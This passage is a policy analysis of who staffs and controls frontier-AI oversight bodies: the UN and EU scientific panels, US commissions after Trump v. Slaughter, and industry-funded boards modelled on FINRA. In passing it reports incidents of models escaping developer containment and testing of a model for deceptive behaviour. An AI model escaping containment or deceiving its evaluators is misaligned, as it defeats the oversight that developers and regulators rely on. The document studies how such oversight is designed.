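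The secretariat is a weaker point. Oweke writes that governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it and preferred to draw on many UN agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The three bodies that reviewed the applicants therefore also support the members they helped to choose. According to the FAQ, their role is to enable the scientific work, not direct it. But whoever prepares the papers and books the speakers has some influence over what busy, unpaid members read and hear.

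A more serious allegation came in September, when Ahmed (2026) claimed in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Without corroboration, this should be treated as only an allegation. A tie to a donor is also less direct than a tie to a company, and its importance depends on whether the donor still stands to gain from the company's success. Published declarations would let other people check such claims.

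Tucker and colleagues describe three ways that other scientific bodies handle declarations of interests, from most to least open. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Confidential review may draw franker answers, and it keeps people's family finances off the internet. But it requires the public to trust the committee, and it rules out studies like the one on patent examiners.

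Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. Openness did not protect the European Medicines Agency in March 2024, when a drug company won a case at the EU's highest court over the impartiality of experts who had advised the agency.

### How the EU filled 60 seats

The EU's scientific panel is closer to enforcement than the UN's. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the panel's rules. The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026.

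Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the AI Act, writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the member states were able to insist on national quotas because the Commission needed their approval for the regulation. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have at least one national on the panel and may have at most three. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of the 60.

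Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone ready for the job. He wanted the European Commission to use an exception that lets it leave a country out if no applicant qualifies or if the panel would otherwise lack some area of expertise. The Commission's list of members shows it hardly did so. All 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland have seats, and only Liechtenstein has none. Nationals of these countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum. The other 11 went to people from countries such as Canada, the United States, Britain and China.

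The quotas may have done less harm than Zenner feared, because they go by nationality rather than place of work. A German who works in London fills a German seat. Still, a guaranteed seat for a country with few qualified applicants gives its government a chance to influence the selection. Applicants may attach a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise, and if only two or three people qualify, that statement could decide who is chosen. Zenner urged the Commission not to trust governments' recommendations blindly.

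By drafting the selection criteria, officials shaped the panel before anyone applied. The regulation specifies expertise in AI and its effects, "including expertise pertaining to applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate". The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omits that clause from its selection criteria and lists eight areas, most of them about the dangers of general-purpose models, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and theft of models. Rights appear only as items within broader areas. This is a reasonable choice for a panel that will help to police frontier developers, which is the reason given in the call. If the Commission had instead asked mainly for experience of bringing AI products to market, the same procedure would have produced a very different panel.

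Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member of the EU panel. One shared member proves little, but if the same well-known people sit on every new body, they will bring the same blind spots to each.

### What the EU panel can do, and who decides

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a risk across the EU. An alert needs votes from a majority of the members (31 of 60). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

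The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The request needs a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, and authorisation from at least a third of the members, or 20. The AI Office again has two weeks, and it can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. It must give its reasons and report regularly on requests and decisions to a board of member state representatives. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see any information received.

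Both thresholds count all members, not only those who vote. A company could therefore stop an alert without persuading anyone to defend it, since 30 members who were absent, undecided or too busy would be enough. As the regulation is worded, a member who stands aside because of a conflict of interest also has the same effect as a vote against the alert. The panel cannot fix this itself, because its rules of procedure cannot lower the threshold.

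Outside the vote, most of the decisions belong to the Commission:

| Decision | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | General Assembly in outline, Secretary-General in detail | Commission, within limits that member states approved |
| Who shortlists | Three UN bodies | Commission |
| Who appoints | General Assembly, in one vote on the whole list | Commission |
| Who picks the chair | The members | Commission, after the members recommend someone |
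| Who assigns tasks | The members | Commission, after consulting the chair |
| Who supplies the secretariat | UN digital office, with two agencies | AI Office and the Commission's research centre |
| Who can dismiss a member | The resolution names nobody | Commission |

The AI Office is in an unusual position because it ran the selection, helps supply the secretariat that checks members for conflicts and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure, and decides what happens to the panel's warnings. Members can be dismissed only for a reason, such as breaching the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the call for applicants adds a looser ground, being "no longer capable of contributing effectively". Terms last two years and all end together, because a replacement serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. The Commission can renew members as often as it likes, so every two years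 it can keep those it found useful and drop those it found tiresome without dismissing anyone.

Companies would find this panel fairly hard to capture directly, since they would have to influence dozens of people from about 40 countries. They would do better to influence the Commission, which could keep a critic away from sensitive tasks to avoid a quarrel with a company or the US government. Several rules limit this danger. The AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone. Members can start work on an alert without the Commission's permission, although the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, except where this would reveal trade secrets or harm the "strategic interests of the Union", which is a broad exception.

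The regulation's list of documents to publish does not include alerts. If the AI Office published the date of each alert and why it closed the alert, even without the technical details, outsiders could see whether the Office was ignoring its own experts.

The panel is too new to show whether any of this matters in practice. In October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say when models had escaped containment and what they had changed as a result. This suggests that the AI Office listens to the panel when the two agree about what is urgent, but its response to an unwelcome alert will be more informative.

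### Does the independence rule cover evaluators?

Unlike the UN, the EU has a real independence rule. A member may not be an employee of an AI provider or "in a contractual relationship" with one during the term, and applicants had to meet the same condition when they applied. The rule does not cover earlier ties, so someone who left a company the day before applying would pass. It also does not impose a cooling-off period after the term or forbid shareholdings, but members must declare a current investment if it exceeds €10,000 in one company or carries at least 5 percent of the votes.

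People who work for organisations that test models are the difficult case. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the panel's German members, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model for deceptive behaviour before its release in 2024. Such tests depend on an agreement with the developer. Read literally, the rule does not exclude the testing organisation's staff, because the agreement binds their employer and not them personally. The same reading allows a professor whose university has a research contract with Google. The legal distinction is clear, but the evaluator's employer needs the developer's goodwill regardless of who signed the agreement. The distinction is harder still to maintain for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee.

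The declaration form partly fills the gap. One question covers jobs and consultancy over the past five years, and another covers support that the applicant's research organisation received from any body with an interest in the field. Support includes non-financial help, so applicants ought to declare free computing power or special access to a model. A fee that a developer pays an applicant's employer for testing fits neither question well, but the form ends with a general question about anything else that could seem to undermine independence.

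A declared interest does not disqualify anyone. Commission officials review each form and can reject the applicant, appoint the person without conditions, or appoint the person but keep them out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The European Commission publishes the members' declarations and biographies in a single document, so anyone can find out who employs a member and compare this with the employer's known agreements. (It asks search engines not to list the forms, so a search for a member's name may not find them.)

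The rules do not require the Commission to publish what it concluded from a form. A reader can therefore learn that a member's employer works with OpenAI, but not necessarily whether that member helped draft the questions to OpenAI. The tie does not show bias, and someone who has tested OpenAI's models may well know best what to ask. Publishing the restrictions on each member would take almost no effort and would show whether a member with such a tie had helped draft the questions.

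### What financial ties did to votes on medicines

AI panels have taken too few votes for anyone to study whether members' ties to industry affect them. The FDA has a much longer record of votes by committees of outside specialists, who judge whether new drugs are safe and effective. Their votes are advisory, like the AI panels' opinions.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties had about a 52 percent chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review, compared with 63 percent for members with a tie only to that company and 84 percent for members who served on an advisory board only for that company. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such tendency to favour it.

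A company tends to recruit advisers who already think well of its drug, and some of them would have voted for it without being paid. Still, if working with industry in general made experts lenient, members with several ties should have been lenient too, and they were not. The leniency seems to come from loyalty to one company, or dependence on it.

Even a clear bias may not change many outcomes. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Excluding the members with conflicts would have made most of the margins less favourable to the drug, but it would not have reversed any majority. Similarly, if ten of the EU panel's 60 members had a tie to one developer, and the tie affected their votes as much as it did at the FDA, the developer would gain about one vote, which would matter only if the panel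 was almost evenly split.

The result about multiple ties applies less well to AI. Drug companies compete for the same patients, so a member paid by two rivals has little reason to favour either. An evaluator who works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may also be fair when comparing their models. But all three companies would gain from a high threshold for what counts as a dangerous model, and on questions like this, each tie gives the evaluator a reason to favour the same answer.

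### Excluding experts or managing their conflicts

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wants a much stricter rule than the one the EU adopted. In its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it argued that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that officials must therefore eliminate conflicts of interest rather than try to manage them. It also warned that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not impartial, citing the 2024 judgment on the European Medicines Agency's experts. It expected no shortage of candidates, since European governments already fund excellent academics.

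Zenner, by contrast, thinks members may have some contact with industry if enough others have no ties and the group as a whole is impartial. The best people in the field often have such contact through research grants, contracts to test models by attacking them, or policy work. In his experience, earlier European expert groups consisted of generalists who were involved in public debate but had little to do with the technology, and their results were mixed. He wanted independent evaluators on the panel because they have found out what models can do without working for the companies that built them. A strict version of the ICCL's rule would exclude many of these people.

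In 2007 Congress made the FDA reduce the number of waivers it gave to advisory committee members with conflicts of interest. In 2012 Congress lifted the cap on waivers after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill seats with qualified specialists. The complaints are evidence that stricter rules make qualified members harder to recruit, though some came from people who would have gained from looser rules.

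The two AI panels suggest that an oversight body can ban current company staff and still find enough experts. The EU imposed such a ban and still drew hundreds of applicants and filled all 60 seats, some with people who have tested frontier models. The UN had no such ban and gave a tenth of its seats to employees of large technology companies. It is much less certain that the EU could also have excluded everyone whose employer has an agreement with a developer. The ICCL is confident that it could have, given the number of good academics in Europe, but few of them have had the kind of access to frontier models that evaluators get.

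The choice is also less stark than either side suggests, because panel members don't all have the same influence. On the EU panel, a rapporteur and two contributors do most of the work on a task, and they alone see a developer's confidential documents, so each of them can shape an opinion far more than a member who only casts one vote in 60. The strictest rule should therefore apply to these roles. Nobody should draft an opinion on a company that has an agreement with their employer, even if they can still vote on other matters. For questions that affect every developer, such as where to set a threshold, the drafters should have no ties to any developer. Experts whom these rules exclude can still contribute what they know. The ICCL itself suggested moving experts with conflicts to the AI Act's advisory forum, where industry has seats, and the panel can question outsiders at a hearing if three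 members ask for one and the chair agrees. The conclusions of those hearings are public, so other experts can check what a company's contacts told the panel.

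## Appointment by presidents, governors and legislatures

The UN and EU panels only advise. Elected politicians usually choose the leaders of bodies that can fine a company or take it to court. The standard American model has been the independent commission. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them, but the president may not dismiss them merely for disagreeing with him. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection from dismissal is unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The reasoning probably applies to most similar regulators, so anyone designing a federal regulator for frontier AI now has to do without that protection.

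### How an independent commission works

The FTC is the usual example. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). A statutory for-cause removal rule allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

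| Part | Threat it answers | How a politician can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The president nominates | Regulators for whom no elected person answers | Choose for loyalty |
| The Senate confirms | Unqualified friends of the president | Leave the seat empty |
| Several members decide together | One biased or bribed person settles a case | Let the membership shrink |
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new president replaces everyone at once | Press members to resign early |
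| Party balance | One party uses the agency against its opponents | Nominate a sympathiser from the other party |
| For-cause removal | Dismissal over an unwelcome decision | Allege a cause |

Most of these parts protect a commission from a government, and only a few do much to protect it from companies. A confirmation hearing can expose a nominee's ties to industry, but companies lobby senators too. Fixed terms and for-cause removal can make capture by a company worse, because a commissioner who has adopted the industry's view can stay for years and is hard to remove.

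### Whether political appointees run things well

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), by the political scientist David Lewis, compared federal programs run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants. Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office graded programs from 0 to 100 on how well agencies designed and ran them. Programs under a politically appointed bureau chief scored roughly five points lower than comparable programs under a career civil servant. The appointees had more education on average and more management experience outside government, but neither was related to the grades. Career managers had more experience in the bureau and more time in the post, and both were related to the grades.

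The graders worked for the president who had chosen the appointees, so favouritism should have hidden a gap like this. But presidents don't place appointees at random, and may send them to programs that are already in trouble. The jobs also differ, since bureau chiefs manage staff and budgets while commissioners mostly decide cases and rules. The finding about experience is the most useful one for an AI body. A career in business is a common argument for a nominee, but it did not predict the grades. The career managers' advantage came from knowing their bureau, but no government office has decades of knowledge of frontier models to pass on, so the advantage might be small at first.

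### Whether party balance changes who gets appointed

Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel found in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018) that party-balance rules affect the ideology of a president's appointees. They estimated the ideology of more than 500 appointees from their campaign donations, and members from the opposing party held views well apart from those of the president's own party. Many scholars had assumed that presidents complied with the rules by finding Democrats who thought like Republicans, or the reverse. The difference between the two groups of appointees grew as the parties sorted themselves by ideology, which left few conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans to nominate.

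The study measures what appointees believe, but two members out of five still lose every vote that splits along party lines. They are useful because they see the same files as the majority, can publish a dissent, and can tell Congress what the majority would rather not disclose.

How much party balance would help with AI depends on whether views of the companies follow party lines, which so far they do only loosely. The main House proposal of 2026 had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. A commission of three Republicans and two Democrats could consist of five people who all think well of the frontier companies. Party balance guards against capture by a party, but it does little to prevent capture by an industry that has support in both parties.

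### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to reinstate her, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners.

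The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reversed that order by 6 votes to 3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts started from the first words of Article II of the Constitution, which give "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that one person cannot carry out every law, so officers act on the president's behalf, and a president who must answer for what they do has to be able to dismiss them. *Humphrey's Executor* had avoided this conclusion by classing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected those labels and concluded that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court.

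The judgment decides only the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. Justice Sotomayor's dissent names several of these agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which advocates of AI licensing often cite as a model.

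### The argument about accountability

Roberts's practical argument is that if the president cannot remove commissioners, nobody answers to the public for what the commission does, because voters can reward or punish a president but cannot vote out a commissioner. He also doubts that insulating an agency from the president takes politics out of it. In his view, it often shifts influence to Congress, which controls the agency's budget and statutes. He cites in support a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenters.

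The argument has some force for AI in particular. Suppose a company gradually wins over a majority of an AI commission. The new rule would let a new president who had campaigned on stricter oversight remove those commissioners immediately. Under the old rule, the president would have to wait for their terms to expire, because it is hard to prove that being too friendly with industry amounts to neglect or malfeasance.

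Sotomayor accepts that accountability matters but says continuity, expertise and impartiality matter too, and argues that Congress and past presidents were entitled to decide how to balance them. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, since they choose its chair, shape its budget and can dismiss members who do the job badly. The agency's priorities changed noticeably from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden.

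She also argues that the other parts of a commission's design stop working if its members are not protected from removal. A president can evade party balance by firing everyone from the other party. He can also cut long terms short, and enough dismissals would leave a commission with one member. She cites the FTC itself as evidence. According to the National Law Review, the agency was designed to have five members from two parties, and the ruling left it with two, both from the president's party.

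Roberts's argument works when the public can see a decision, as when a regulator blocks a famous model and everyone knows which president appointed the regulators. It works badly for a decision not to run a test or open an investigation, since voters never hear about it and have nobody to blame. Earlier evidence on the revolving door suggested that leniency tends to occur in these less visible decisions. Sotomayor's argument has a gap too, because protecting commissioners from the president doesn't make them stand up to companies. For frontier AI, Sotomayor's dissent still seems stronger on balance. A government that depends on a few companies for economic growth and military technology has its own reasons to want lenient findings, and threatening to dismiss commissioners is the most direct way to get them. People who worry more about unelected regulators holding back a useful technology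 will favor Roberts's argument.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* by 5 votes to 4, leaving Lisa Cook in her post at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that the bank's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump had declared Cook removed over allegedly false statements on mortgage documents. She sued, and the government asked the Court to let the removal take effect while the case went on.

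The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises three relevant findings. First, "cause" for removing a Federal Reserve governor means something that implies unfitness for the post, so a wish for a "more congenial" replacement is not enough. Second, a governor must get some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond, and a deadline for responding, and Cook had not received these. Third, the protection from removal is constitutional because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses set up outside the president's full control.

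Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that the majority declined to define "cause" completely, so even with this protection, a president who follows the procedure could try again to fire a Fed official.

The dissent in *Slaughter* asked why monetary policy alone should be exempt. One could argue for exempting AI regulators too, since markets and foreign governments would also want to know that the White House had not dictated a finding that a model is safe. But the majority relied more on history than on the usefulness of independence, and an AI regulator has no predecessor from the 1790s, so a lawyer would have a hard time fitting one into the exception.

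### What Congress can still offer an AI regulator

Congress can no longer guarantee that members of a federal AI commission will serve out their terms even if the president dislikes their decisions, at least when the commission makes binding rules, judges violations or sues companies. It also cannot guarantee that the minority party's seats will stay filled. A well-qualified engineer considering giving up a career and a large amount of stock to serve a seven-year term now has to allow for being removed within weeks.

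The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can prescribe procedures that an agency must follow before it acts, and it can require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present. It can also require more than a simple majority, so that a commission split three to two between the parties needs at least one vote from the minority party.

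The last two can backfire. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act. If the president dismisses both minority members and leaves their seats empty, the remaining three cannot act. This deters a president who wants to use the commission against a company he dislikes, but it lets a president who wants the commission to do nothing achieve that by firing people. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared regulation that was too weak, so for AI, a president who wants inaction is at least as much of a worry as one who wants to target a company.

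The effect of a paralyzed commission depends on the default in the law. If companies may release a model unless the commission votes to stop it, an empty commission can't block any release. If they need the commission's approval first, an empty commission blocks every release, and the companies themselves will press the White House to fill the seats. Requiring approval therefore makes the commission harder to disable, but it also lets the president freeze the whole industry by firing two people, and Congress may decide that this risk outweighs the benefit.

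Another option is to give an oversight body less power but protect its members from dismissal by the president. Roberts wrote that not every office carries executive power, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can simply assist Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, already works this way. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. An AI inspectorate like this could examine models and publish its findings without fear of the president, but it could not fine anyone. Courts might have to settle whether it could compel a company to hand over a model. Because AI companies control most of the information about their products, a protected inspectorate with a right to publish could be more useful than a commission with strong powers whose members fear dismissal. Congress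 could also create both and have the inspectorate report on the commission.

The ruling's effect on staff is less clear. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly remove an agency head's appointees, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may also affect civil service job protections. Most of the people who would test frontier models belong to one of these two groups.

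States have more freedom because Article II covers presidents, not governors. A state whose constitution allows it can still give its AI regulators for-cause protection, and could borrow the rule about evidence, a response and a deadline from *Cook*. However, federal law may temporarily remove this option. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports on a House draft that would override state regulation of AI for three years.

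### Splitting the appointments

A legislature can also divide the seats among several appointers, so that nobody chooses the whole body. California nearly did this for AI in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state senate. Those five seats would have been reserved for people with particular backgrounds, including the AI industry, the open-source community, AI safety, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The speaker of the assembly and the senate's rules committee would have appointed two members each.

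The governor's five appointees would have been a majority of the nine members, and if they had voted together, the other four could not have stopped them. The split would therefore have worked much as party balance does, by including members with a different patron. One party also held the governorship and both chambers at the time, so the patrons were less different than they looked. The reserved seats might have mattered more than the split, because a governor who has to appoint a weapons expert cannot give the seat to a donor with no background in the subject. But the seat reserved for industry would have given the companies a voice in the body that was to oversee them.

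Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, from July 2026, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Federal officials, including the director of NIST, the Commerce secretary and the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, would each select one or more members (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026).

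King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the board would develop the technical evaluations that determine which models count as frontier models. Developers of those models would have to register them and give the National Security Agency the model weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that persuaded the board to choose an undemanding evaluation could keep its model exempt from the law.

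Splitting appointments this way offers very little independence. The director of NIST works under the Commerce secretary, and the president can dismiss all three officials. The split may usefully broaden the board's expertise, since a cybersecurity agency and a standards institute know different people. But if the White House cares who sits on the board, the three officials will choose much as one appointer would. The phrase "one or more" also allows an appointer who is losing votes to add members, unless some other rule fixes the numbers.

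Splitting appointments resists capture only if the appointers answer to different people. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled out the obvious way to arrange this for a federal regulator, which is to let congressional leaders fill some of the seats. Congress had set up the Federal Election Commission with two members chosen by the president, two by the speaker of the House and two by the Senate's presiding officer. The Court held that people whom Congress appoints cannot enforce the law. Congressional leaders can still choose members of bodies that only investigate or advise, which is one more reason to consider an inspectorate.

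Split appointment has drawbacks even where it is lawful. Each appointer may treat the members it picks as its representatives and expect their loyalty. Nobody is responsible for the overall mix, so a board can end up with four lawyers and no one who has trained a model. One slow appointer can also leave the board short of members for months.

### Where the other federal proposals put control

Warner also backed a later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which includes an AI Safety Board. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill can still go through the ordinary process.

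House members have mostly worked with the office that already exists. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, would write CAISI into law as part of the Commerce Department, as set out in Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. This would be worth something. CAISI has no statute of its own at present, which is how the Commerce Department could rename it and change its purpose in 2025. A law would make it harder to abolish. But its leadership would still sit inside a department that the president controls, and since *Slaughter* Congress has had little means of changing that. The draft puts much of the checking outside government instead, through independent audits twice a year, so the choice of auditors would matter as much as the choice of officials. (Bodies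 that the companies run or pay for raise problems of their own.)

Obernolte followed in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A Cabinet department would not be independent, because the president could fire its secretary at will, even though the Senate would have to confirm the appointment. A department designed to restrain the industry could therefore start promoting it after one election.

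### Discretion without a commission

In June 2026, a US directive made Anthropic disable two of its models for 18 days. The government used export controls, which restrict what may go to foreign countries or people. No commission stood between the president's appointees and the company, so the directive took effect without a board vote.

Trahan complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could have the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators demanded answers about how the administration had treated models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, calls the standards for judging a model's risk to national security opaque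 and says basic questions remained about Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release.

These critics belong to the opposing party, and none of this shows that the directive was wrong. A government should be able to stop a dangerous model within hours, which a five-member commission with hearings and a quorum would struggle to do. But outsiders have no way to tell a justified emergency order from a favour to a competitor or a punishment for a company that had annoyed the White House. The same officials could also lift the order as freely as they imposed it, which gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with them.

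Congress could fix part of this without changing the removal power. It could let officials suspend a model immediately, but have the order lapse after, say, ten days unless a commission confirmed it in a recorded vote, with written reasons that omitted only details that would help an attacker. The president could still fire commissioners whose votes he disliked, but he would have to do it publicly and soon after a vote on a named company's model, when Roberts's argument that voters know whom to blame is most likely to be true.

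## Boards set up and paid for by the companies

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, one way to stop a president from dismissing overseers is to put them outside government. A private body can also pay more than the civil service does, but under the main proposals for frontier AI, the companies it checks would fund it. Brokers, accountants and a social media company have all set up bodies like this and tried to stop the funders from choosing the members. These bodies differ mainly in who picks the members and what the funders still control.

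### How FINRA fills its board

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for US brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, and monitors the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the SEC. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it, so they can't just leave when they dislike a ruling.

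FINRA's board has 22 seats, with ten for the industry, eleven for public members and one for the chief executive. Large firms hold three of the industry seats, small firms three and mid-size firms one. The other three represent particular kinds of business, such as floor trading. Public members cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory body.

FINRA's by-law, *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, requires only that public governors outnumber industry governors. Public governors hold 11 of the 22 seats, which is half the board and not the majority people often describe, so the vote is tied if the chief executive sides with the industry.

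The board appoints the public governors from candidates proposed by its Nominating Committee, according to a FINRA press release that Mondo Visione republished as *FINRA Announces Appointment of Four New Board Governors*. Governors serve three-year terms, with no more than two in a row. Because the board makes the appointments, the industry's governors help choose the people who are supposed to balance them. With ten of the 22 votes, they can't appoint an ally on their own, but they can make the committee hesitate to nominate someone the brokers would oppose.

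The SEC appoints none of FINRA's governors, but it must approve changes to FINRA's rules, including rules about who sits on its boards. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the FINRA Regulation Board Composition* (2009), for example, allowed FINRA to alter the board of its regulatory subsidiary. The SEC can also overturn FINRA's disciplinary decisions. The industry's own regulator therefore has a public supervisor with real powers, though the president can now probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will.

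### Whether the public governors stay independent

The main criticism comes from PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* covered the public governors of the time and those who had recently left. Many had joined after long careers in the securities industry. Some were academics or former regulators, but the board rarely included anyone known mainly for protecting investors. PIABA concluded that public governors often gave the industry extra representation.

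FINRA's rule covers a governor's business relationships but not their earlier career, so someone who spent thirty years at a brokerage and then retired can take a public seat. Governors can also be hard to classify. One of the four in the FINRA press release is the general counsel of the Teacher Retirement System of Texas, which invests for pensioners. She previously worked at the SEC and was a partner at a large law firm.

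PIABA's members make their living from claims against brokers, so they have an interest too. More importantly, the review counts governors' backgrounds and does not show that public governors from the industry voted differently from the others. Pham-Kanter's study of FDA committees did find such a difference for members with ties to a single company. The evidence therefore shows that public seats do not always go to outsiders, but not how much this has changed FINRA's decisions.

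An AI body that copied the rule would probably have a worse version of the same problem, because the pool of candidates is so small that former company staff would be the obvious choices for the public seats as well as the industry ones.

### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body modeled on FINRA. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), it would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. Hassabis wrote that its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that it could hire top technical staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

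He wanted a body under government oversight, as FINRA is. The White House considered one, but a draft executive order stalled inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had objected to new AI oversight, and *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

The companies then went ahead without the government. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to launch a standards body with no government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic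 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. This is more ambitious than the mission of the existing Frontier Model Forum, which is to identify good practice, advance safety research and help companies share information (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). But the planners had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or what enforcement powers it would have (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

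As of early December 2026 the companies do not appear to have launched it or named a board. For now, a working group is considering candidates, and nobody has published a procedure for choosing among them. A Chinese summary of The Information's story, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives some of the names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z
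- Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist
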